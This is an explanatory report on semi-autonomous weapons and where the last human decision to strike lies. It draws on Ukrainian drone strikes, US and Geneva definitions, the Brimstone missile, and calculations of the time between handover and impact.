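# Who decides to strike: the last human decision in semi-autonomous weapons

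## How a guided strike unfolds, from search to impact

A guided munition is a weapon that can correct its course after launch. Many recent ones can use an onboard camera and a small computer to follow a moving vehicle, and some can find one without help after the operator's last input. Roughly, a semi-autonomous weapon leaves the choice of target to a person and can do the rest by itself. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. Both have appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine, although drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target were still far more common in late 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). A semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon may hit something minutes or even hours after anyone last touched the controls, which makes it hard to say who decided to strike, and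 when.

### One strike, step by step

In 2025 a Ukrainian crew attacked a warehouse at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. The New York Times described the attack step by step. The weapon was a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that carries explosives and destroys itself on impact. It closely resembles a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it strikes.

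Before the Bumblebee took off, a surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses. Another pilot had already tried twice to hit the site with standard quadcopters, but Russian jammers, which drown out the radio link between pilot and drone, stopped both attempts. A pilot with the call sign Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with the Bumblebee. Other drones do some of the searching themselves. The Hornet, which Ukraine also uses, sends video to its operators while its onboard software spots targets and steers the drone to a strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026).

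The next step was identification. From high over the village, one of the Bumblebee's two cameras focused on the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found the target. A computer can do a narrower version of this job by comparing sensor data with a target profile, which is a stored description of an object such as a truck or a tank. It is harder to see how a camera alone could tell a warehouse with a drone crew inside from an empty one. The two men probably relied on the earlier surveillance as much as on the image.

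"Locked in," Lipa said, and flipped a switch. This was the handover, when an operator passes the rest of the attack to the munition. It was also the point of strike initiation, because from then on the drone would hit the building unless someone or something stopped it. In this strike, the target was chosen and approved at the same point, between two people sitting side by side.

The Bumblebee flew the final approach alone, steering itself onto its target in what is usually called terminal guidance. On the way down it lost its connection with the crew but carried on, adjusting its own heading and speed. It hit an outside wall and exploded while another drone streamed the result. Nobody could tell whether any Russian soldiers were hurt, but Lipa expected the team to move.

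A test that The New York Times watched in western Ukraine gives some idea of whether Lipa could have changed his mind during the dive. NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The company's test pilot placed a cursor over a moving car less than a mile away, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone tracked the car and dived at it. Just short of the windshield, the pilot took back control and banked away. He then repeated the test.

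A person can still call off the attack while the link holds, if the drone has an override. The abort limit is the last moment at which a stop command can prevent the strike. In the test, this limit was very close to impact and depended on the pilot's reflexes and the drone's agility. Over Borysivka, the link dropped before that point, ending any chance to abort at a moment neither man had chosen.

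The distance a drone flies without a pilot is also getting longer. Early Underdog modules could handle the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 they could handle the last 2,000. Small multicopters reach about 70 miles an hour, according to the New York Times article. At that speed, 400 metres takes around 13 seconds and 2,000 metres a little over a minute.

### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

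*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or F2T2EA. Finding means detecting a possible target. Fixing means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and estimating how long it will stay open to attack. Tracking means keeping it under observation, and a crew that loses track of it will probably have to fix it again.

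The decision to strike is made in the step called "target". Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. In the "engage" step, the order goes to a unit, which has to receive and understand it before striking. The assessment step covers the damage and whether to attack again.

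These steps can overlap, and an aircraft with both sensors and weapons can run through the first five on its own. But approval still comes before the order, and the order before the impact, so there is always a delay between approval and impact. The Joint Chiefs therefore require identification to continue throughout the engagement, in case something changes that would affect the decision. This helps only if someone can act on what they see. At Borysivka a second drone was filming, so the crew might well have noticed a change around the warehouse, but they could have done nothing about it once the link had gone.

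Doctrines also differ over when positive identification takes place, meaning reasonable certainty, just before attack, that the object in view is the valid target. In *JP 3-60* it results from the fix step, before the decision to engage. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a NATO procedure in which the operators who carry out the attack must obtain it before they engage. The difference hardly matters for a warehouse, but it matters a great deal for a truck that has driven through a village since it was identified.

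### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this work happens before launch depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that in deliberate targeting, planners identify and locate the target in advance, often by days or weeks. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity. Staff may have known that the target existed but not where it was, or it may have emerged during other operations. Some targets of both kinds are time-sensitive, meaning that they can be hit only within a short period.

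Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, so the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats it as a mistake to equate "deliberate" with buildings and "dynamic" with vehicles. Mark Odom, a retired US brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that in multiple exercises American divisions abandoned their deliberate plan on the day and struck targets dynamically.

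NATO's deliberate targeting process has six phases, and nobody launches a weapon before the fifth. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, lists the phases as setting objectives, developing targets, matching weapons to them, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. By the fifth phase, NATO's governing council has approved broad sets of targets, analysts have studied them, and a commander has approved a prioritised list with advice from lawyers and others. Ekelhof concludes that target selection runs through several phases and need not be directly connected to the use of a weapon.

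Sari similarly describes selection as repeatedly narrowing a pool of candidates. This is convincing for a bridge that has been on a target list for two weeks, but Sari acknowledges that in dynamic targeting, staff apply the same filters faster and less formally. When a drone crew comes across a truck, two people may do much of the narrowing in their heads within minutes, so their decision at the screen matters far more.

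### How much the weapon does after launch

Under direct control, a pilot steers the weapon to impact over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. The pilot can switch targets or break off until nearly the end, but jamming can cut a radio link at any point. Other drones fly to coordinates someone entered beforehand and hit that spot whatever is there.

A fire-and-forget weapon needs nothing more from the shooter after release, so the crew can take cover or turn to something else. What the shooter knows at release depends on when the weapon locks on. With lock-on before launch, the seeker (the sensor in the weapon's nose) has the target in view while the weapon is still on its launcher, and the gunner confirms the target before firing. The Javelin anti-tank missile works this way. With lock-on after launch, the seeker acquires a target in flight. Sometimes an operator points out the target over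 a video link. In other cases the seeker homes in on whatever fits its target profile, and nobody need have seen the target. The Bumblebee crew locked on after launch, with two people watching.

Loitering munitions further lengthen the time between launch and impact. Kelsey Atherton's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, published by Brookings, compares two weapons that attack surface-to-air missile sites. The HARM missile detonates about four and a half minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The person launching a Harpy therefore has to predict what will be within its reach a couple of hours later, whereas someone firing a HARM already has a fair idea of what is there.

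Long endurance does not determine who picks the target. The Switchblade, which American soldiers carry, also counts as a loitering munition, but it flies for about 15 minutes and can be guided by video during the attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate these weapons usually classify them by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

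The terms are useful, but they describe moments better than weapons, because all three can apply to a single flight. Lipa and Bober were in the loop when they chose the building. If their drone had an override, they were on the loop for the first part of the dive. They were out of the loop once the link dropped.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Experts and Ukrainian officials interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once it was close, its software picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drones of this type that investigators examined in the city had no antennas, so no one could call them back after launch.

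A video feed, however, proves little about who is in charge. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) reports that it was very difficult to establish what part the Hornet's software plays in the decision to strike, and that the manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system.

### Who pulled the trigger

With a rifle, the person who picks the target also approves the shot and fires it, and the bullet arrives almost at once. A guided strike separates these acts. On the Ukrainian front, a drone often takes more than 20 minutes to get from launch to its final approach, according to the New York Times.

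At Borysivka, somebody judged that the warehouses were worth a third attempt. Bober agreed on the building, Lipa flipped the switch, and software guided the drone to one patch of wall. Without any one of these steps, the strike would have failed or gone differently, so each could be called the deciding step. Bigger operations involve more such steps. Commanders can delegate many targeting decisions, but Tollast and colleagues point out that ministers and senior officials keep some of the most sensitive ones for themselves, and they may be far from the launcher in both distance and time.

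This makes some official assurances less clear than they sound. Ukraine's position is that a human must make any decision to strike, Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025. They also described Ukrainian drones that lock onto the image of a target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. These drones are compatible with Ukraine's position if "the decision" means locking onto the target, but not if it means the choice at the last moment when stopping would still have been right.

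It is more useful to ask where the last human decision lies, meaning the last human input that can change whether, or at what, the weapon strikes. There are four main possibilities:

- At activation, a person launches the weapon or switches on its search, and what it hits then depends on its settings and on what its sensors come across.
- At the choice of a particular target, a person picks out this truck or that building and the munition completes the attack on it.
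- At confirmation or veto, the munition proposes a target and a person either has to approve it or has a limited time to reject it.
- At impact, a person can redirect the weapon or call it off until practically the moment it hits, which takes a link that survives to the end.

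## What makes a weapon semi-autonomous

The Bumblebee at Borysivka was probably a semi-autonomous weapon under American policy, which classifies weapons by who chooses the target. It flew the last stretch alone and out of contact, but two people had already picked the building. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years looking for similar wording that most of the world could accept. A warehouse is an easy case under either approach, but convoys, homing missiles and back-up targets are harder.

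### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in its glossary. An autonomous system "can select and engage targets" without further operator input once activated. A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

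Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. The operator only has to keep control over the decision to select the target.

The Department also has a category for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which let people end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People's ability to stop these weapons does not make them semi-autonomous, because the weapons can still select and engage targets without anyone's input. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that searches for, tracks and fires at airborne threats by itself, seems to be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as long as its crew can halt it.

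The Directive does not apply to mines, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example over a wire. A quadcopter that a pilot steers by fibre-optic cable into a truck is therefore probably neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous under the Directive.

The definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Department removed the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 version, but the Department defines an operator as a person, so the term still refers to a human. There is no sign that a 2026 revision has changed the wording, and Sari was still quoting the 2023 text as current in August 2026.

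The two main definitions can overlap, however, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do. A munition that can pick its own targets but comes with instructions never to use it that way would meet both definitions as worded. The Department partly deals with this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when deciding which weapons need senior approval.

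### The Geneva wording

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator intervening.

Under sub-paragraph 1A, a system can be an autonomous weapon even if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group ...". A munition that a crew programs to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore an autonomous weapon, while one that the crew sends after a particular tank beside a bridge is not. The draft has no separate category called "semi-autonomous",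 but this exclusion covers nearly the same weapons.

The group took a long time to agree on a definition, largely because of the word "identify". In 2019 the experts had agreed to speak of "identification, selection or engagement". In May 2025 the Chair shortened this to "select and engage", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes. If the definition required a weapon to do all three without help, a government could argue that its own weapon doesn't identify targets by itself because a human wrote the target profile.

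Other delegations replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary with weapons outside the intended scope of the discussion. The question was one of the most debated of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed restoring the word and defining it as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile.

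The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), restored "identify" but left out the definition. It also added the first version of sub-paragraph 1A, under which a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the target parameters. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair explained that this was a response to fears that "identify" would narrow the category. Human Rights Watch welcomed the addition in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) but still had some concerns about "identify".

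In March 2026 some delegations made the opposite complaint, warning that the draft might now cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armies already use and can use lawfully. The exclusion for specific targets first appeared on 5 March, during that session, and reached the wording quoted above in June.

The two sides disagreed over whether the list should include "identify" because they were worried about different weapons. One side did not want a state to exempt a hunting drone by pointing to the human who programmed it. The other wanted to keep ordinary anti-tank missiles out of a treaty on killer robots. Sub-paragraph 1A addresses both worries directly, so the meaning of "specific" now matters far more than whether "identify" is in the list.

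### Detecting, classifying, choosing, approving, engaging

Sari found at least five meanings of "identify" in the Geneva discussions, ranging from noticing that an object is there to judging that it is a lawful target. It helps to separate five acts that people often run together. Suppose a munition is flying over a road with three trucks on it:

- Detecting means picking out three objects from the background.
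- Classifying means comparing them with a target profile and labelling them as trucks of a certain kind.
- Choosing means settling on the middle truck, as opposed to the other two or none of them.
- Approving means giving permission to attack that truck.
- Engaging means carrying out the attack.

The first two acts produce information, and the third commits the weapon to a target. Sari argues that this must be the difference between "identify" and "select" if the two words are to mean different things. The Department of Defense distinguishes them less clearly. It defines target selection as "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", but also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The distinction depends on the words "for engagement", so software that labels an object as a truck has not selected it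 unless it also labels it as the truck to hit.

"Select" can also be read more narrowly. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Geneva group that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one based on its own reasoning. If selection requires such reasoning, hardly any weapon now in service is autonomous.

Approval is the easiest of the five to overlook. When a weapon attacks whatever matches its profile, as the Harpy does with radars, the match takes the place of a person's approval to strike that particular object. But a weapon can still be semi-autonomous under the US definition even if software detects a truck, classifies it and puts it on a screen, as long as the operator really controls the decision to select it.

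It is also unclear whether a weapon selects a target when only one is present. Sari points out that selection normally requires alternatives, and that a mine just reacts to whatever sets it off. A munition that finds a single truck on an empty road has no other target to compare it with, but it could still either attack or not. It would be strange to call the same munition autonomous on a busy road but not on a quiet one.

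### How large or vague can a target group be?

The Department of Defense allows an operator to select either a single object or a "specific target group". Its examples of a group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

The definition sets no limit on the number of targets, the area or the time. A convoy of 40 trucks could stretch for several kilometres and mix with other traffic. If an operator selects the convoy, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though that is the last human decision and the software chooses which truck to hit. The software also has to work out which vehicles belong to the convoy, and it may well mistake a civilian truck that has joined the line since the operator last looked for part of it.

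On 1 September 2026, Norway proposed a way to distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Its delegate gave an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate as an example of a specific target. Members of a specific group would share a clear identity because they are together in space and time, like a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group, even if the operator had singled out each of them, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous.

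That last result is odd, because someone who has chosen three individuals has decided more than someone who has chosen a convoy. The American definition avoids the problem by allowing "individual targets" in the plural.

On 4 September the Chair read out the understanding on which the group had worked, according to another United Nations transcript. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, and not a category within which the system determines what to attack. This excludes "all tanks in this valley", but it does not fully explain why a formation is different, since the system may also determine which member of it to attack.

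A more practical test might be whether the operator could have pointed to every member of the group at the handover. "Those six trucks by the bridge" would pass, but "any truck that crosses the bridge tonight" would fail because trucks that arrive later could fit the description. The test is stricter than the American definition and would probably rule out a convoy half hidden by trees, but it would stop a group from growing after the last human decision.

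### Missiles that lock on after launch

A missile that locks on after launch may not be able to distinguish the tank the launch crew saw from any other tank. The Department of Defense still counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", roughly the area the seeker covers when it switches on.

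This makes the classification depend on facts outside the missile, such as how recent the sighting is, how fast the target can move and what else is nearby. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers a little over 800 metres in a minute, so after a one-minute flight it is still within a fairly small circle. If the flight takes 20 minutes, as flights on the Ukrainian front often do, the truck could be more than 16 kilometres away. Unless somebody keeps watching it and updates the munition, the order to hit that particular truck has by then become an order to hit whichever truck the munition finds.

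The United States told the Geneva group in 2025 that operators generally fire such weapons when they expect the seeker to find their intended target. That seems fair for a short flight towards a target somebody is watching. However, Sari notes that if the operator widens the settings so that the seeker may acquire any target of a certain class within a search area, the weapon becomes more like one that finds its own targets.

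The weakest part of the American definition is probably that the Department does not say how likely a correct lock-on has to be. Two crews might each do everything possible to maximise that probability, with one reaching 99 per cent and the other only 60. It is hard to believe that both have selected the target in the same sense.

### Back-up targets and delayed attacks

Suppose an operator picks a command vehicle for a munition to hit, and a fuel tank beside the road for it to hit instead if the vehicle has gone. The weapon is still semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person has selected each individual target and the software only determines which one to attack. The same weapon might count as autonomous under Norway's reading of the Geneva wording, because the two targets do not form a group.

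If the operator instead permits an attack on "any other military vehicle nearby", a person has selected only a class for the second target, so the munition operates as an autonomous weapon once it stops pursuing the first. The hardware is the same in both cases. The label depends on a setting that somebody may have chosen a few minutes before launch, which is a good reason to record that setting in the order to strike.

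A separate problem arises when a munition is assigned a particular truck but may wait for a good moment to attack it. The Department lists the timing of fire among the functions that software in a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. In Geneva, Brazil argued that a person's choice of a specific target should not be enough to take a weapon out of the category of autonomous weapons, and the Chair suggested that personnel should also have to decide when to engage.

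The United Nations transcript of 1 September records little agreement on timing. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the attack follows. China pointed out that weapons that wait for something to trigger them have existed since the First World War, and that their users cannot know in advance when that will happen. The United Kingdom preferred to refer to the "circumstances" of the engagement, and the United States to the "timing of attack". Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack beforehand, only anticipate them. The understandings that the Chair read out three days later did not deal with timing.

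Israel's point is strong, since waiting does not change who picked the truck. But an operator who selected it when it was in an empty field at noon did not decide to hit it outside a school at two o'clock. That is a good reason to put a time limit on the operator's choice, though less obviously a reason to call the weapon autonomous.

### Keep, update or replace the American definitions?

The existing definitions are attractive mainly because they do not depend on any particular technology. They do not mention AI, and they apply equally well to a radar-guided gun from around 1980 and a drone with a neural network. Delegates in Geneva valued the same quality in their own draft. Nigeria, for example, praised the draft as technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session.

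Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Tan thinks the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has shown that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made a similar complaint before the current Directive was issued, pointing out that officials had begun to write about "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining the term. The 2023 glossary still has no entry for it.

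New entries about AI would not settle the hard cases, because a missile with a simple heat seeker raises the same question about its acquisition basket as one with a trained image classifier. An update would help more if it set limits on target groups and stated how confident a crew must be that the seeker will find the right object.

Sari argues that people and machines share the work of both identifying and selecting targets, even with a fully autonomous weapon. Sari therefore makes a more radical proposal, to base the definition on how they divide that work instead of on a list of verbs. The argument is about the Geneva text but applies equally to the American one. However, the division of labour is a matter of degree, and officials deciding which weapons need special approval want a yes or a no. Sub-paragraph 1A is a reasonable compromise because it reduces the division of labour to whether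 people determined the specific target.

The Geneva talks also offer an alternative to the word "intended". In the understanding of 4 September, the Chair said that the characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already called the July version of the paragraph workable and principled, and urged states not to reduce its scope.

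If the Pentagon adopted the same approach, a munition able to pick its own targets would count as autonomous even if that ability went unused, and rewriting the manual would not change this. But many ordinary homing missiles can lock onto the wrong tank, so they would count too unless the Pentagon added an exclusion like sub-paragraph 1A. Someone would then again have to establish what the crew had chosen before each launch.

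## When the human picks the target and the munition finishes the attack

With most of Ukraine's AI-guided attack drones, the pilot marks one object on a screen and the munition follows that object until impact. The mark makes it easy to establish what the crew chose. This kind of handover is probably the most common today, and it also looks like the easiest to defend, since a person has seen the target and chosen it.

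### From lock to impact

Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In the systems she describes, the pilot watches the drone's video while flying it to the area by hand and looking for the target. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot locks the drone onto it with a single command, and from then on the drone flies itself.

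The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this for CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim as long as the radio link holds, for example towards thinner armour.

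According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot can lock onto anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher. The article compares the tracking to the autofocus on an ordinary good camera. Such simple software follows an image without checking what it shows, so the pilot both chooses the target and approves the attack. As at Borysivka, the pilot initiates the strike by locking on, but the last human decision comes later if the pilot can still call off the dive.

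### Why jamming made this common

The radio link tends to fail close to the ground, where a pilot flying by hand needs it most. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew FPV ("first-person view") drones, which the pilot steers while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. Hills and buildings blocked the signal at low altitude, so pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it there. These pilots also made their last decision early, but they had no software to correct the aim.

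Jamming made it much harder for pilots to steer drones into their targets. CSIS found that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from farther away can cross that zone without its pilot's control. Ukrainian software could at first recognise targets from about 300 metres, but the average in combat had risen to about a kilometre by early 2025. Automatic tracking also helps when there is no jamming, because the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes it hard for a pilot to hit a moving vehicle manually.

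A fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming, but it can snag. Jajcay reports that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and that several pilots he spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones.

### How many drones have it, and how often they hit

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Ukraine's defence minister put that year's supply of FPV drones at 3 million (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*), so half would have been about 1.5 million.

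There seems to be no public count of how many drones received this final guidance. The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in this form. That is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' report that hand-flown drones were still far more common in late 2025. Perhaps many units had some guided drones but few had enough of them.

The technology has since spread to larger drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. RSIS (2026) cites analysts' assessment that drones of this intermediate range carried out 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The hit rate can't be calculated without the number of launches. In early 2025, operators of the long-range Lyutyi still flew most final approaches by hand. By June 2026,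 the defence ministry was describing a switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

The best-known hit rates come from Bondar's interviews. Several people in the Ukrainian military and industry agreed that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, gave Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, but it rests on preliminary results from one brigade using his products.

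By Jajcay's count, his team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of its sorties without AI guidance, or on 20 to 30 per cent of missions including those it had to turn down. Compared with the 43 per cent figure, a guided drone that hits 80 per cent of the time succeeds about twice as often, which is an impressive improvement but well short of fourfold.

His numbers also allow a rough check on the claimed improvement. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's sorties. If terminal guidance had turned all of those into hits, the hit rate would have risen to 74 per cent, within the range Bondar's interviewees gave. But this assumes that each pilot had found the target before the jamming started and that nothing else would have gone wrong. For a team like Jajcay's, 70 to 80 per cent is possible but probably optimistic.

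Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, was much less impressed. He told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting that his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. The word "hit" is also used fairly loosely here, since Bondar's interviewees expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius". That is good enough for a trench but may only disable a tank.

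### How Brimstone got its laser

Britain's Brimstone missile went in the opposite direction. It entered service in 2005 as a fire-and-forget weapon with its own radar, for fast jets to use against massed enemy armour. The crew could launch it at vehicles they could not see and leave it to search a set area. This was a serious drawback in Iraq and Afghanistan because, as Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* points out, a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on radar.

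In 2007 the Royal Air Force (RAF) began an urgent programme to add a laser seeker to its Brimstone missile. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile steers towards the reflection. As long as the missile depends on that reflection, a person can redirect it by moving the laser, and so keeps some control until shortly before impact. Crews first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009, according to CSIS.

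Rules of engagement were a major reason for the change. FlightGlobal called the original radar seeker "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for those wars, and Defense Media Network reports that the rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact. Neither article quotes the rules, but the manufacturer's own data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), advertises an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

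The rules were only one reason for the new seeker. In June 2008 the head of the RAF said that it would give "more capability against the targets we're up against", FlightGlobal reported. According to Think Defence, the forces also lacked a small precision weapon for buildings and other unarmoured targets. The missile's developer had suggested a laser version in 2000, but the Ministry of Defence had not taken it up. The rules therefore probably explain why the laser version became urgent more than why it was first proposed.

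The RAF also kept Brimstone's radar guidance. In September 2011, near Sebha in Libya, its Tornado jets found a large group of armoured vehicles and fired about two dozen Brimstones in a salvo, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning. Later, over Syria and Iraq, the rules required positive visual identification and lock-on before launch, so crews used laser guidance and stayed in control until impact, according to UST Media. The missile could use either radar or laser, so the rules for each operation determined when the last human decision came.

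MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) recommends a third mode, which combines laser and radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. In a 2013 test, the newer Brimstone 2 used laser to acquire a vehicle moving at 70 miles an hour, then switched to radar for the last part of the flight. A person marks the vehicle and the munition finishes the attack, which is close to what happens when a Ukrainian pilot uses a lock.

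Britain could move the last human decision closer to impact partly because its forces faced little or no jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ukrainian crews often have to make that decision before the drone comes within range of a jammer.

### The gap between decision and impact

A person's control over a projectile depends partly on how long it takes to arrive and on what could change in the meantime, as Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues. The length of the gap is easy to calculate. For a stationary target, it is the distance left to fly at the last human decision, divided by the munition's speed:

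*time to impact = distance ÷ speed*

As an illustration, suppose that a pilot hands over at 1,000 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. It will hit 40 seconds later. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 56 metres in that time, enough to come out of a house and reach a truck parked across the road. Other handover distances at the same speed give these figures:

| Distance at handover | Time to impact | Distance a walker covers | Distance a car covers at 50 km/h |
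|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | about 280 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 56 m | about 560 m |
| 2,000 m | 80 s | 112 m | about 1,100 m |

If the pilot keeps watching but the link fails 400 metres from the target, the pilot has had 24 seconds to change their mind, and nobody can stop the attack in the last 16. If the picture and the command together are delayed by two or three seconds, the pilot has to react 50 to 75 metres earlier, and the time in which nobody can stop the attack grows to 18 or 19 seconds.

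Manufacturers who say an operator can stop an attack therefore need to specify at what distances. The abort function on the drone in the example works for only 24 of its 40 seconds. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 loitering munitions and found that makers say most of them let the operator authorise each strike and call it off if conditions change. They argue that control may nevertheless be "more nominal than meaningful". In a shorter article, they add that much of the public information comes from sources associated with the manufacturers.

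Handing over control later would shorten the gap. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes control for the final 500 metres, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. At the same speed, the drone would cover that distance in 20 seconds. But the pilot has to lock on before the drone comes within the jammer's range. If the jammer reaches 300 metres, the gap can hardly be shorter than 12 seconds unless the drone flies faster.

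If the target is moving, the time to impact depends on how fast the drone closes on it. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes about 67 seconds to catch a truck that is 1,000 metres ahead and driving away at 10 metres per second, but only about 29 seconds if the truck is driving towards it. Chasing from behind gives a pilot more time to react, as Bondar notes, but it also gives other people more time to get in the way.

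### Did the human decide?

*Autonomous Systems Wage War* quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying of small drone swarms, "You set the target and they do the rest." When a single drone dives at a parked tank in an empty field, it is true that the human decided to strike, but that claim is harder to defend if something changes after the drone locks onto its target.

Suppose the drone in the example has locked onto a military truck, and 20 seconds later a cyclist stops beside the truck. The drone is now 500 metres away and will lose its link in four seconds. With the signal delay, the pilot has perhaps one or two seconds to notice the cyclist and call off the attack. A pilot who sees the cyclist in time and does nothing has decided to strike with the cyclist there. If the cyclist arrives ten seconds later, nobody can make that decision because the link is already lost.

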